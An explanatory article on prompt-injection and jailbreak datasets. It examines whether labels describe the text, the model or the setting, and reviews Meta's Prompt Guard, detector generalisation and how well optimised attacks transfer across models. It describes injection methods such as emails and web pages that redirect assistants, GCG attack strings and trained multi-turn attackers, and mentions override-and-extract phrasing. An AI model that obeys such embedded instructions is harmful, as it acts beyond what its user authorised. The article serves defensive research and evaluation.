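# Prompt injection labels: do they describe the text or the model it was tested on?

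## What an injection label can mean

A prompt injection is text placed in a large language model's input in an attempt to make the model follow instructions its user or operator did not authorise. Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots and AI assistants, and many products let them use tools to send emails, edit files or make bookings. The developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and the email or web page that the user wants summarised all reach the model as text. Current models do not reliably separate the instructions from the material, and prompt injections exploit this weakness. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the chat. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts the text in outside content, such as an email, which the model processes while working for somebody else.

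Researchers and security companies collect such texts in datasets, often with a column that labels each text as malicious or benign. The same text can take over one model and have no effect on another, so it is unclear whether the label describes the text, the model someone tested it on, or the situation in which the model read it.

### Injections and jailbreaks

Many of these datasets also contain jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model give help that it was trained to refuse for safety reasons. *SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct injections, defines a jailbreak by its goal and its target, which is the model's own safety training. It defines an injection by how it works, which is by overriding the instructions of an application or a user. The two categories overlap, but neither contains the other. A text that makes a translation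 tool write harmless program code is an injection but not a jailbreak. A role-play prompt sent to a model with no system prompt can be a jailbreak, but it is not an injection, because there is no instruction to override.

Dataset makers do not always distinguish the two. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, pooled 18 datasets, about 105,000 texts, under a single malicious-or-benign label. The malicious label covers injections, jailbreaks, attempts to extract hidden information and plain requests for restricted content, which may involve no trick.

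### How a labeled dataset comes about

Some datasets begin as competitions. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest that ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. Participants wrote emails to a simulated assistant while a simulated user made a fixed request, such as a summary of the latest messages. An email succeeded if the assistant's search retrieved it, the defences missed it, and the model then sent an email with the right content to the right address. The 839 participants made 461,640 submissions, containing 208,095 distinct prompts.

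Each raw record identifies a contest level, and the level determines the target model, the defence and how the assistant retrieved its emails. Separate flags show how far the submission got. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) sorts these flags into six labels, from "email retrieved" to "full success", and reports full success in 0.814% of the first phase and 0.337% of the second. Data from HackAPrompt, a 2023 contest, has a similar layout. *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers* (2025) shows that the HackAPrompt table has separate columns for the model, the model's reply and whether the injection worked.

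Other labels are assigned without testing the prompt on any target. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test set for detectors, draws its benign examples largely from public collections of ordinary prompts. A language model paraphrased each one, and the paraphrase kept the original's label. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) describes a set of 33,965 prompts labeled by a vote among language models. A prompt counts as malicious if at least two models classify it that way, and as benign if at least one classifies it as benign, so with three voters a prompt could meet both conditions. The vote shows how the models classified the wording, but not whether the attack works.

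Developers use these datasets to train detectors, which are classifiers that flag suspected injections or jailbreaks; Meta's Prompt Guard is one. Testers send the malicious texts to a model and count how often the attacks succeed. Defenders also share known attacks so that others can block them. For example, the organisers of LLMail-Inject used attacks from the first phase to build a blocklist for the second.

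One label will not serve all of these uses equally well. A detector meant to warn of attempts should probably learn from failed attempts too, whereas a stress test needs attacks that have worked somewhere. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore suggest training detectors on the subset of about 29,000 prompts that triggered the email tool, whether or not a defence caught them. For testing new defences, they suggest the subset of about 3,000 that also got past the existing ones.

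### One email, three labels

Suppose a conference organiser emails a participant the date of a workshop and, in the last sentence, asks any AI assistant reading the message to add the workshop to the recipient's calendar. A dataset maker could attach three different labels to this harmless email.

A presence label marks a text that contains an attempt to redirect a model, whether or not any model follows it. An annotator can assign it here by reading the email. An outcome label records that a particular model, in a particular setting, followed the text's instructions, so assigning it requires running the model. An authorisation label records that following the text would exceed what the user or operator allowed in that setting. Assigning it doesn't require running the model, but the annotator has to know what the recipient asked for.

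Suppose that Model A tends to follow instructions it finds in emails and that Model B ignores all of them.

| The recipient's request | Model | Presence: attempt in the text? | Outcome: did the model comply? | Authorisation: would complying exceed permission? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise this email | A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summarise this email | B | Yes | No | Yes |
| Do whatever the organiser's email asks | A | Yes | Yes | No |
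| Do whatever the organiser's email asks | B | Yes | No | No |

The email is the same in every row, but the outcome changes with the model and the authorisation changes with the request. In the last row, Model B has failed to do its job rather than resisted an injection.

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about an instruction in a document to send a completed report to a given address. The instruction is part of the content if the user wants a summary, but it is a legitimate command if the user tells the agent to carry out the document's instructions. Privacy scholars use a related idea, contextual integrity, to judge a flow of information by the norms of its setting.

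*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds this dependence into its definition. It classifies an input only in relation to a higher-priority instruction. The system prompt has the highest priority, followed by the user's message and then tool output. An input is misaligned if it contains an instruction that attempts to override the intended task, and aligned if its instruction is consistent with that task. Any other input is a non-instruction input. The paper's example of an aligned input is a grammar checker's advice to a writing assistant to simplify complex sentences, which is phrased as a command but helps with the task. Jia, Wang and colleagues argue that existing detectors typically treat any input that contains an instruction as malicious, and that most benchmarks lack the aligned instructions that would expose this error.

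It can also be hard to tell from the text alone whether an injection is present. Chang and colleagues mention an email asking for details of a share offering, which may be an honest request from a colleague or an injection from someone else. Many attacks in LLMail-Inject read like ordinary office emails. When Abdelnabi and colleagues reran their defences on first-phase attacks that had triggered the email tool, two versions of a text-based classifier caught only 60% and 68%. The released data therefore includes a label for whether each submission was an attack attempt. A language model assigned the labels, and the researchers agreed with 198 of the 200 they checked manually.

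### The formal setting

Damianakis and Psounis put these pieces into symbols. A model receives a context C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is the data: retrieved documents, web pages, the output of tools and so on. The attacker writes a text x and inserts it into u for a direct injection or into a piece of d for an indirect one. T(C, x) stands for the context after the insertion. The model produces a response R, and a judge decides whether R satisfies the attacker's objective O in violation of the policy in force. The judge may be a program, another model or a person. Because a model's output is partly random, success is a probability:

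ρ(x) = Pr[JUDGE(R, O) = True], with R drawn from LLM(T(C, x))

The attacker looks for the x that maximizes this probability. If the recipient wants only a summary, but the assistant makes a calendar entry in 30 of 100 readings of the workshop email, the estimate of ρ(x) is 0.3.

An outcome label must specify the whole context, the inserted text, the model, the objective and the judge, and a single run gives only one draw from the distribution of outcomes. Damianakis and Psounis define the set of successful attacks as the texts whose ρ(x) reaches a chosen threshold, for a fixed context and objective. ρ(x) also depends on the model, although the notation shows only x, so a different model gives a different set. They acknowledge that their classification of attack texts leaves out this dependence, and the same forgery may succeed on one model and fail on another.

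To assign an authorisation label, an annotator needs s, u and x, the position of x in the context, and any policy that governs that position, but not the model or its response. To assign a presence label, the annotator needs little more than x, but must still assume at least that some application surrounds the text. This is because *SoK: PIAtlas* defines injection in a way that excludes any text with no system prompt or user request to override, however the attacker phrases it.

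The judge in this formula combines two of the labels, because it returns True only if a response both meets the attacker's objective and breaks the rules. In the third row of the table, Model A does what the email asks, but the judge should still return False because the recipient allowed it. If a dataset stores only the judge's verdict, readers can't tell that case from one in which the model ignored the email.

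An earlier definition includes the attack's outcome. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, say that an attack modifies the data so that the application accomplishes an injected task instead of the user's task. Their running example is a job applicant who adds a line to a résumé so that an automated screening tool answers "yes". Read literally, this definition excludes a line that the tool ignores. A few lines away, a looser wording says only that an attack aims at this result, which would include the failed line. The literal definition requires an outcome label and the looser one a presence label.

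Chang and colleagues describe each injection along nine dimensions. For the dimensions that concern its effects, they label what the attacker designed the text to do, so the label stays the same when an agent behaves differently from run to run. They recommend reporting the observed outcome separately. Six of the nine dimensions still depend on the setting, because labeling them requires knowledge of the user's task or the surrounding system, such as whether the system treats the source of the text as trusted or keeps a memory between sessions.

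### Success rates, transfer and detector scores

Comparisons between models and between detectors rely on a few standard terms:

- The source model is the model on which testers first found an attack to work. If 40 of 100 texts work on Model A, then A is the source model for those 40.
- The target model is the model on which they are now testing the attack. If they send the same 40 texts to Model B, then B is the target model.
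- The transfer rate is the share of attacks that worked on the source model and also work on a given target model. If 10 of the 40 work on B, the transfer rate from A to B is 25%.
- The attack success rate is successful attacks divided by attacks tried, on one model under stated conditions. If 12 of the original 100 texts work on B, its attack success rate is 12%.
- AUROC measures a detector: it is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive above a random negative. If the malicious text gets the higher score in 90 of 100 random pairs, the AUROC is about 0.90. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

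The two percentages for Model B come from the same experiment and differ because they have different denominators. Selecting only texts that have already worked somewhere usually raises the percentage.

Results on LLMail-Inject show how much an attack's success depends on the model. After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed collected attacks on four models that had not been used in it. The attacks had not been tuned to any of these models. The attack success rate was 58% on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini, 32% on Meta SecAlign 70B (a model trained to resist injections) and 22.8% on GPT-5 with high reasoning. The conditions differed slightly, because the two GPT-5 models received the emails marked as tool output. All four models are old by late 2026, so these rates don't show how vulnerable current models are.

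A text may also be recorded as a failure because a filter caught it, even though it redirected the model. In the first phase of the contest, the model called the email tool in 7,200 (4%) of the about 180,000 submissions that escaped detection, and in 34,000 (19%) of the roughly 183,000 that a defence detected.

A single "malicious" column cannot be an outcome label, because the outcome changes with the model and the defence. Fomin counts all 9,998 texts taken from LLMail-Inject as malicious. Damianakis and Psounis find that only 1.4% of the distinct submissions to that contest achieved their objective, so unless the 9,998 are an unusual selection, most of them failed against the model and defence they were tested against. The column could serve as an authorisation label inside the contest, where the simulated user never asked the assistant to send the email, but a user with a different inbox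 might have authorised the same action. It is closest to a presence label, although competition data can include submissions that are not attacks.

The label also reflects where a text came from. Of the 17 datasets Fomin uses for testing, after merging two of the original 18, six are entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so a detector that recognises the dataset can often get the label right without recognising an attack. Fomin trained one classifier to identify the source dataset from a language model's internal activity, and it was right 96.6% of the time. A separate detector of malicious texts reached an AUROC of 0.996 when its test examples came from the same datasets as its training examples, and 0.912 when each test dataset was excluded from training. Fomin does not claim that recognising the source explains the whole drop. Both AUROC scores measure agreement with the labels,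 not whether any model would have followed the instructions in the texts.

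## A detector that labels text without naming a model: Meta's Prompt Guard

Prompt Guard is a small classifier from Meta, the developer of the Llama language models, that screens text before a language model reads it. It takes a string and returns a label. It doesn't need information about the user's request or the model that will read the text, so its label must be based on the wording. Meta has released two versions and changed its definition of an attack between them.

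### From three classes to two

*Prompt-Guard-86M*, the first version of Meta's detector, sorts text into three classes, according to its July 2024 model card (public description). The "injection" class covers content that appears to contain out-of-place commands or instructions directed at a language model. Meta's example is a polite request to recommend one product above all others. The "jailbreak" class covers explicit attempts to override the system prompt or the model's conditioning, such as text telling a model to disregard its instructions and reveal its system prompt. Any other text is "benign". Injected text that also uses a jailbreaking technique gets the "jailbreak" label.

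These names don't match the usual definitions. Meta's example of a jailbreak is a prompt injection in the ordinary sense, because it attacks an application's instructions and asks for nothing that safety training would obviously forbid. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) tested the detector for *PromptShield* and found that it classified the greeting "hello!" as an injection. Meta's developers told them that the "jailbreak" label was closer to the paper's definition of prompt injection, so they used that label instead. Anyone who combines Prompt Guard 1's output with another dataset by matching label names will get many labels wrong.

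Meta kept two attack classes so that developers could filter user messages and third-party content differently. It suggested filtering only jailbreaks from user messages, because developers usually want to give users some freedom in how they talk to an application. It suggested filtering both classes from web pages and other third-party content, which should not normally contain instructions for a language model and where an injection can harm the user. The developer therefore supplied the missing context by choosing which labels to act on for each source. Meta also warned that the same prompt can be benign in one application and malicious in another, and recommended further training on each application's own data.

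*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) presented the second version of Prompt Guard in April 2025 as part of a set of defences that Meta uses in its own products. This version labels text as benign or malicious. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, a model card that covers both sizes of the new detector, defines a prompt as malicious if it explicitly attempts to override instructions that the model already has. The label depends only on the intent to supersede the developer's or user's instructions, not on whether the prompt is harmful or the attack is likely to succeed.

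According to the same card, Meta dropped the "injection" class because its objective, detecting prompts that may cause unintentional instruction-following, was "too broad to be useful". *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, Meta's documentation for developers, calls the change a simplification. Meta gives no examples of what went wrong. Judging by the wording, one difficulty may be that recipes and instruction manuals are full of commands, and some model might follow almost any of them. A reader can identify an explicit attempt to override instructions from the text alone, but whether a text may cause a model to follow instructions depends on the model.

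Version 2's narrower rule excludes some real attempts. The workshop email from the previous section should get a presence label, but it never asks the assistant to set aside other instructions, so it is benign under a strict reading of the rule. The same is true of the product recommendation that Meta used as an example of an injection in version 1. Prompt Guard 2's "malicious" is therefore a presence label for only the more explicit attempts.

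### What Meta's figures measure

Meta compares the two versions, 86M and 22M, on two tests. The names give the approximate number of parameters in the main part of each detector.

| Detector | AUROC (English) | Recall at 1% false positives (English) | Attacks prevented in AgentDojo at 3% utility reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% | 67.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.998 | 97.5% | 81.2% |
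| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 0.995 | 88.7% | 78.4% |

The AUROC and recall figures come from a private benchmark for jailbreak detection, built from datasets that Meta did not use in training. Recall at 1% false positives is the share of malicious texts that a detector flags when its threshold is set so that it also flags 1% of benign texts. Given 10,000 benign texts and 100 malicious ones, each detector would raise 100 false alarms. Prompt Guard 1 would catch about 21 of the attacks, and the larger Prompt Guard 2 would catch about 97.

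AUROC shows little of this difference because it covers every threshold, including many that would flag too many benign texts for practical use. Meta attributes the improvement to a new training objective that discourages overfitting to the benign examples. The test measures how well the detector's scores agree with the labels and doesn't require a target model, so a text can count as a correctly detected attack even if it has never worked on any model.

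AgentDojo does involve running models. In this test environment, AI agents use tools to carry out a user's tasks, and the tools' output contains injections meant to divert them. The last column gives what Meta calls the attack-prevention rate, at a setting where the detector reduces the agents' usefulness by 3%. Three competing detectors scored between 12.9% and 22.2%. These results depend partly on the model behind the agents, which Meta does not name in the card. Meta also does not explain whether an attack that would have failed without a detector counts as prevented.

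Recall also varies widely with the test set. At about 1% false positives, Prompt Guard 1 caught 71.4% of the indirect injections that Meta took from its CyberSecEval tests, 21.2% of the attacks in the private benchmark and 12.8% of those in PromptShield. Part of the difference comes from which labels counted as a detection. Meta accepted either attack label in the CyberSecEval test, while Jacob and colleagues accepted only "jailbreak".

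A mismatch between definitions can also make a detector look worse than it is. Fomin tested Prompt Guard 2 at a setting where it flagged 0.4% of benign texts. It caught 48.5% of jailbreaks, 37.3% of indirect injections and 36.7% of harmful requests. Under Meta's rule, a harmful request that doesn't try to override anything should be labeled "benign", but Fomin counts that label as a miss. The mismatch doesn't account for the low recall on indirect injections, which the detector is supposed to catch.

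### How other datasets get their labels

Meta trained Prompt Guard on a mix of public datasets, its own synthetic injections and data from attempts to defeat earlier versions. Public datasets come with labels that their makers assigned in different ways, usually without running a target model.

One way to label a text is by its source. In Fomin's collection, all 10,000 emails from the Enron archive are labeled benign, and all 10,114 texts in the Mosscap set, which come from attempts to extract a protected password from a model, are labeled malicious. The label doesn't record whether the model gave up the password. A smaller dataset from the AI company deepset contains both kinds of text, so the source alone doesn't determine the label. Fomin's copy has 546 texts, of which 37% are labeled malicious. These texts are also labeled only as malicious or benign, without identifying a target model.

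Another way is to label each text by how it was made. For the benign examples in PromptShield, Jacob and colleagues used ordinary tasks with their inputs, such as a request to summarise a passage, along with the passage. For the malicious examples, they used published techniques to insert an unrelated instruction into the input, and added entries from the HackAPrompt contest.

PromptShield also counts chatbot conversations as benign, because a bare chatbot has no application prompt for an attacker to subvert and users are unlikely to attack themselves. The label therefore depends on the setting, though still not on the model. Under Prompt Guard 2's rule, an explicit demand to disregard earlier instructions is malicious wherever it appears, but PromptShield would label the same demand benign if a user typed it into a bare chatbot.

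Jacob and colleagues did test 200 of their injections, all carrying the same harmless instruction to print a set phrase, on four models. The attack success rate was 43% on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 58% on GPT-4o mini and 59% on Llama 3. All 200 are labeled "injection", yet at least 41% failed on each model. The models are old by late 2026, but the result shows that even when a label correctly marks an injection as present, whether the injection will succeed can remain very uncertain.

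Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, instead searched for injections already on the web. They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of injections and looked for them in 1.2 billion URLs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They added results from two services that index internet-connected servers. The search produced 31,206 matches.

Two reviewers then sorted the matches, often judging groups of similar ones together. They asked whether each text functioned as an instruction to an automated model or only described or quoted one, and they confirmed 15,387 injections. They rejected more than half of the 27,860 matches from Common Crawl. Tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases as injections, so a labeler may need to read the surrounding page even to decide whether an injection is present.

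Many of the confirmed texts are not clearly malicious. About 4,100 are meant to protect personal information or copyrighted material from automated reuse, and about 3,100 are meant to expose AI bots, for example by asking any AI to include a telltale word in its reply. A website owner may have good reasons to include such text, but an agent that obeys it may still be disobeying its user. Khodayari and colleagues also report that 99% of the injections directly attempt to replace the model's task. Their search method probably raises that figure, because many of the phrases they searched for are demands to abandon earlier instructions. A request without such a demand, like the one in the workshop email, would probably not match.

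The labeling involved no target model, but Khodayari and colleagues then tested a sample of 100 distinct injections on 13 models. They asked each model to summarise the affected web page, presented in four formats, and checked all 5,200 responses by hand. The models followed the injection in 81 responses, or 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for small models, 1.2% for large open models and 0.6% for closed-source models.

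Page format also affected compliance, which was 3.9% when the models received plain text and 1.1% when they received HTML. HTML preserves signs that the website had hidden the instruction from human readers. Some of the apparent resistance was failure to process the page. With the complete server response as input, 25.8% of runs ended in an error, mostly because the page was too long for the model. The experiment covers only summarisation, so it doesn't show how often an agent with access to email or payments would follow the same instructions.

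### When the detector meets a new dataset

As the previous section described, a detector trained on pooled datasets can get many labels right just by recognising which dataset each text came from. Fomin tested for this by training on all the datasets except one, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each dataset.

Six of the datasets have official test sets, which allow a direct comparison with a detector trained on the same source. The figures below are for a detector that reads the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta language model. The two accuracy columns use somewhat different samples of each dataset.

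| Dataset | Accuracy after training on the same source | Accuracy with the source left out |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The fall varies from 1.2 to 25.4 points. Fomin repeated the experiment with detectors based on three other language models, and across all four the AUROC fell by between 8.0 and 16.5 points on a 100-point scale. Deepset's small fall is only partly reassuring, because the detector was wrong about a fifth of the time even after training on other deepset texts. Deepset's official test set has only 116 texts.

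The gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contain a substantial share of both labels, so recognising sources that are entirely malicious or entirely benign can't explain the whole drop. Differences in subject, style or what the dataset makers meant by "malicious" could explain some of that gap. For example, a detector that has learned to look for overridden instructions has little basis for flagging a plain request for restricted information.

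Fomin also tried to remove the signals that identify a dataset. Of the 50 features with the most weight in one version of the detector, 14 owed much of their predictive value to a particular dataset in the training data. Removing those 14 changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated. In another experiment, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the model's internal activity that best predicted the source. Average accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 points. It rose by 21.4 points on LLMail-Inject but fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent, a set of injections aimed at agents that use tools. The signals that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that identify an attack. None of the seven standard remedies that Fomin tried closed the gap.

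These experiments are only indirect evidence about Prompt Guard, because Fomin did not retrain it with datasets left out. Meta's own figures for version 1 show a similar pattern. Recall fell from 99.9% on jailbreaks from the same sources as the training data to 97.5% on an outside set, while the false positive rate rose from 0.4% to 3.9%.

### What text-only labels are good for, and what they leave out

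Despite these problems, there are good reasons to label text without running a model. The first is that it takes less work. Khodayari and colleagues had to check 5,200 responses by hand to learn how 13 models reacted to 100 injections. Testing all 15,387 confirmed injections the same way would take about 800,000 runs, and the results would describe models that their developers may soon replace. A presence label requires one decision about each text, and the reviewers could often make that decision for a whole group of similar texts at once.

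Text-only labels are also stable, because the wording of a saved email stays the same even though a model's response to it can change between runs and versions. Meta offers the same Prompt Guard 2 for its Llama 3 and Llama 4 models, and a developer could also put it in front of a model released next year. When that model is released, nobody will have a record of which attacks work on it. Outcome labels from older models would help only to the extent that the same attacks work on the new one.

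Failed attempts are also worth detecting. Meta recommends Prompt Guard for identifying bad actors and patterns of misuse, and someone who has failed fifty times to hijack an assistant may succeed on the next try. Failed attempts are also useful as training data, because a detector trained only on texts that worked on Model A could miss attacks that fail on A but work on Model B.

The main drawback of leaving out the model is that the label doesn't show which systems are at risk. Suppose a company finds 1,000 flagged web pages in its assistant's logs. Its security team can infer that the pages probably contain attempts to override instructions, but not which of those attempts would work on its own assistant. The team can't use the labels to decide which pages to investigate first, or to judge whether switching to another model would reduce the risk. It would have to run the texts on the models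 in question.

A detector that reads only an email, and not the user's request, must give the email the same score whether or not the user has authorised the action it asks for. It can therefore do no better than chance at telling the two cases apart.

A "benign" label can mislead in the same way as a "malicious" one. Under Prompt Guard 2's rule, the workshop email is benign because it contains no explicit override. The label is the same for Model B, which ignores instructions in emails, and for Model A, which will add the event to the calendar without the user's permission.

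## Machine-optimised attacks tested on models they were not built for

Some attacks come from automated search, in which a program tries many versions of a text on one model and keeps those that bring the model closer to following the injected instructions. Because researchers choose that model, they can run the finished text on other models and see whether its outcome label still holds.

### Early claims about universal strings

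The best-known search method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It needs access to the source model's internal calculations and usually produces a string of word fragments that means nothing to a human reader. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported that strings optimised on open models, whose weights anyone can download, also made closed commercial models produce harmful content. This suggested that an attacker could prepare a string on an open model and use it against almost any other. If so, a dataset maker could reasonably label the string malicious without naming a model.

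In 2024, Meade and colleagues found that machine-optimised attack strings were far from universal. This gave researchers reason to test transfer for each pair of models instead of assuming it.

### Strings optimised on one Qwen model

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested GCG on AI agents in AgentDojo, the test environment that Meta used for Prompt Guard. An attack succeeds there only if the agent carries out the attacker's action, such as sending an email or transferring money, and a program checks this.

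The source model was Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. Each injection placed the attacker's instruction, in plain words, between two optimised strings. Hofer and colleagues fitted each single-task attack to one task pair, meaning one user request combined with one attacker goal, and each universal attack to 18 task pairs at once. They then ran the same texts on seven other models without further optimisation.

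| Model | Single-task attacks | Universal attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5 | under 2% | under 2% |
| GPT-5 mini | under 2% | under 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

These figures cover 20 task pairs on which attacks had already worked at least once on Qwen3-4B. Over all 80 pairs in the main experiment, the success rates on Qwen3-4B were only 23.0% and 24.1%. Comparing that 24.1% with the 36.0% on Qwen3-32B would wrongly suggest that the strings worked better on the larger model than on the one they were built for.

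Within the Qwen family, the universal attacks kept about three quarters of their success rate on Qwen3-32B and nearly half on the "Thinking" model, which reasons at length before answering. Some of that success may come from the plain instruction in the middle of each attack. On Qwen3-4B, the instruction alone worked about 25% of the time in AgentDojo's Slack tasks and 20% in its banking tasks, but almost never in the other two task groups.

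Outside the Qwen family, the attacks nearly always failed. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, and Hofer and colleagues suggest that it may share more exploitable structure with Qwen than the other commercial models do. They conclude that differences in architecture and training matter more than size. The attacks still worked on Qwen3-235B in about a quarter of runs, although it is almost 60 times as large as the source model. However, all four targets from other families are commercial models. Testing a small open model from another developer would have helped to show whether the attacks failed because of the change of family or because of the extra protection around commercial products.

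The result doesn't refute the 2023 finding, because Zou and colleagues tested jailbreaks, which don't require an agent to take an exact action. Hofer and colleagues also note that optimising on several source models together, as Zou and colleagues did, could produce strings that transfer better.

### Attacks in ordinary language

Optimised attacks can also consist mostly of readable sentences. In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with jailbreak prompts in ordinary language, optimised parts of them on Qwen2.5-14B, and tested the results on 45 other models. They made two versions of each prompt, and the figures below are averages of the two.

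| Target models | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | 17.5%, 20.8%, 24.2% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-4o | 29.5%, 32.9%, 36.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash, 3 Pro | 36.2%, 39.2%, 47.5% |
| Llama (4 models) | 24.0% to 50.2% |
| Gemma (5 models) | 32.4% to 43.9% |
| Other Qwen models (10 models) | 35.5% to 60.6% |

Wu and colleagues call these figures transfer success rates, but they divide by all the prompts, including those that failed on the source model, so these are attack success rates in the sense used here. The corresponding rate on the source model was 60.0%.

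Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed fewer than 2% of the GCG injections but gave an unsafe reply to about 21% of these jailbreaks. The two tests differ in task, source model and judge as well as wording, so readability is only one possible reason for the gap.

The unoptimised prompts also succeeded 21.4% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B and 15.7% of the time on a mid-sized Gemma 3 model. Optimising them on Qwen raised those rates to 41.2% and 43.9%, but made almost no difference on Llama 3.2 11B. Wu and colleagues do not report unoptimised success rates for the closed models, so it is unclear how much of the 20.8% success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is due to optimisation.

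Attacks optimised on a model were not always the most successful against it. Prompts optimised on Qwen2.5-32B succeeded against that model 20.1% of the time, while prompts optimised on the 14B model succeeded against the 32B model 56.5% of the time. A low success rate for prompts optimised on a model therefore doesn't show that the model is hard to attack.

A method of attack can transfer even when no single text does. In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to jailbreak other models in conversations of up to five turns. Each of the attacker's messages after the first depends on the target's earlier replies, so the conversation differs for each target. The table shows the attacker's success rate on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set.

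| Attacker's training target | On Qwen2.5 7B | On gpt-oss-20b | On Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 22.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.8% | 43.2% | 45.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 85.3% | 82.4% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.3% | 49.9% | 80.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.1 8B | 90.6% | 83.6% | 84.5% |

Training against Qwen roughly doubled the attacker's success on all three models, though gpt-oss-20b (an open model from OpenAI) and Llama were harder targets even before training. The attacker trained against Llama did slightly better on Qwen than the one trained against Qwen. These rates measure the attacker, and a saved copy of one of its conversations might do much worse on a new target, so a dataset of these conversations can't use the attacker's success rate as an outcome label for each text.

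### How much the model family matters

In some tests, the conversational attacker also did better on models from the same family as the one it was trained against. After training against Qwen2.5 7B, it succeeded 70.7% of the time on the 14B version, 67.3% on the 32B version and 64.2% on the 72B version. Its success rates on gpt-oss-20b and Llama were 43% to 45%.

Training against a model from the same family gave no advantage on Google's models. An attacker trained against the open model Gemma 3 27B succeeded 68.8% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 70.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacker trained against gpt-oss-20b and Llama, neither of them a Google model, reached 79.7% and 77.8%. He and colleagues attribute this attacker's success to the variety and strength of the two models it was trained against.

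JailBound's results show almost no family effect. Averaging its figures model by model gives 47.6% for the ten other Qwen models and 46.1% for the 26 open models from other families. Wu and colleagues don't claim that family similarity explains their results.

An apparent family effect can also arise because one family is easier to attack. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling*, compared several kinds of direct injection on the same five tasks, such as getting a model to reveal a secret key or give a false answer about a document. Qwen2.5 7B was the source model for both the GCG strings and the optimised readable prompts below.

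| Attack | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG strings | 58.7% | 20.7% | 6.7% | 5.6% | 0.7% |
| Human-written prompts | 73.4% | 59.2% | 33.3% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| Readable prompts before optimisation | 58.0% | 60.6% | 44.4% | 37.0% | 23.2% |
| Readable prompts after optimisation | 71.6% | 64.8% | 44.0% | 44.4% | 23.2% |

The human-written prompts came from earlier research and online communities, and nobody had fitted them to Qwen2.5 7B for this test. They still worked best on the two Qwen models and worst on GPT-4o mini. If they had been machine-optimised on Qwen, the same pattern would have looked like evidence that attacks transfer better within a model family. A transfer test therefore needs a baseline measure of how vulnerable each target is to unoptimised attacks.

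### Does readability explain the difference?

One explanation for these results is that unreadable strings exploit details of a particular model, while readable attacks exploit tendencies that many models share, such as following a clearly worded instruction. The table from Li and colleagues tests this idea most closely because every row uses the same tasks and targets. The GCG strings and the unoptimised readable prompts succeeded almost equally often on the source model, but on GPT-4o mini the strings succeeded 0.7% of the time and the readable prompts 23.2%.

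Li and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a language model to predict. The GCG texts averaged 17,464, and the optimised readable prompts averaged 128.

Much of the transfer in this test came from prompts that already worked before optimisation. Optimisation raised their success rate by 13.6 percentage points on the source model, but left it unchanged on GPT-4o mini and slightly lowered it on Llama 3.1. However, Li and colleagues had already selected the starting prompts for success, by drawing on attacks that people had written for an online game and keeping the core instructions that did best in a trial on Qwen2.5 7B. On two further tasks not used in training, optimisation raised success by 12 to 24 points on all five models, so it can improve transfer, but whether it does depends on the task.

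Readable attacks don't always transfer, either. The human-written prompts in the table never worked on GPT-4o mini, although they succeeded 31.7% of the time on that model in the two further tasks. Hofer and colleagues also used a language model to write readable injections. Injections written to openly override the user's task often worked on Qwen3-4B at the first attempt but largely failed on GPT-5. Even when the search ran directly against GPT-5, its injections succeeded in fewer than 5% of runs. The successful ones fitted in with the user's task, and many would probably count as benign under Prompt Guard 2's rule because they contain no explicit override.

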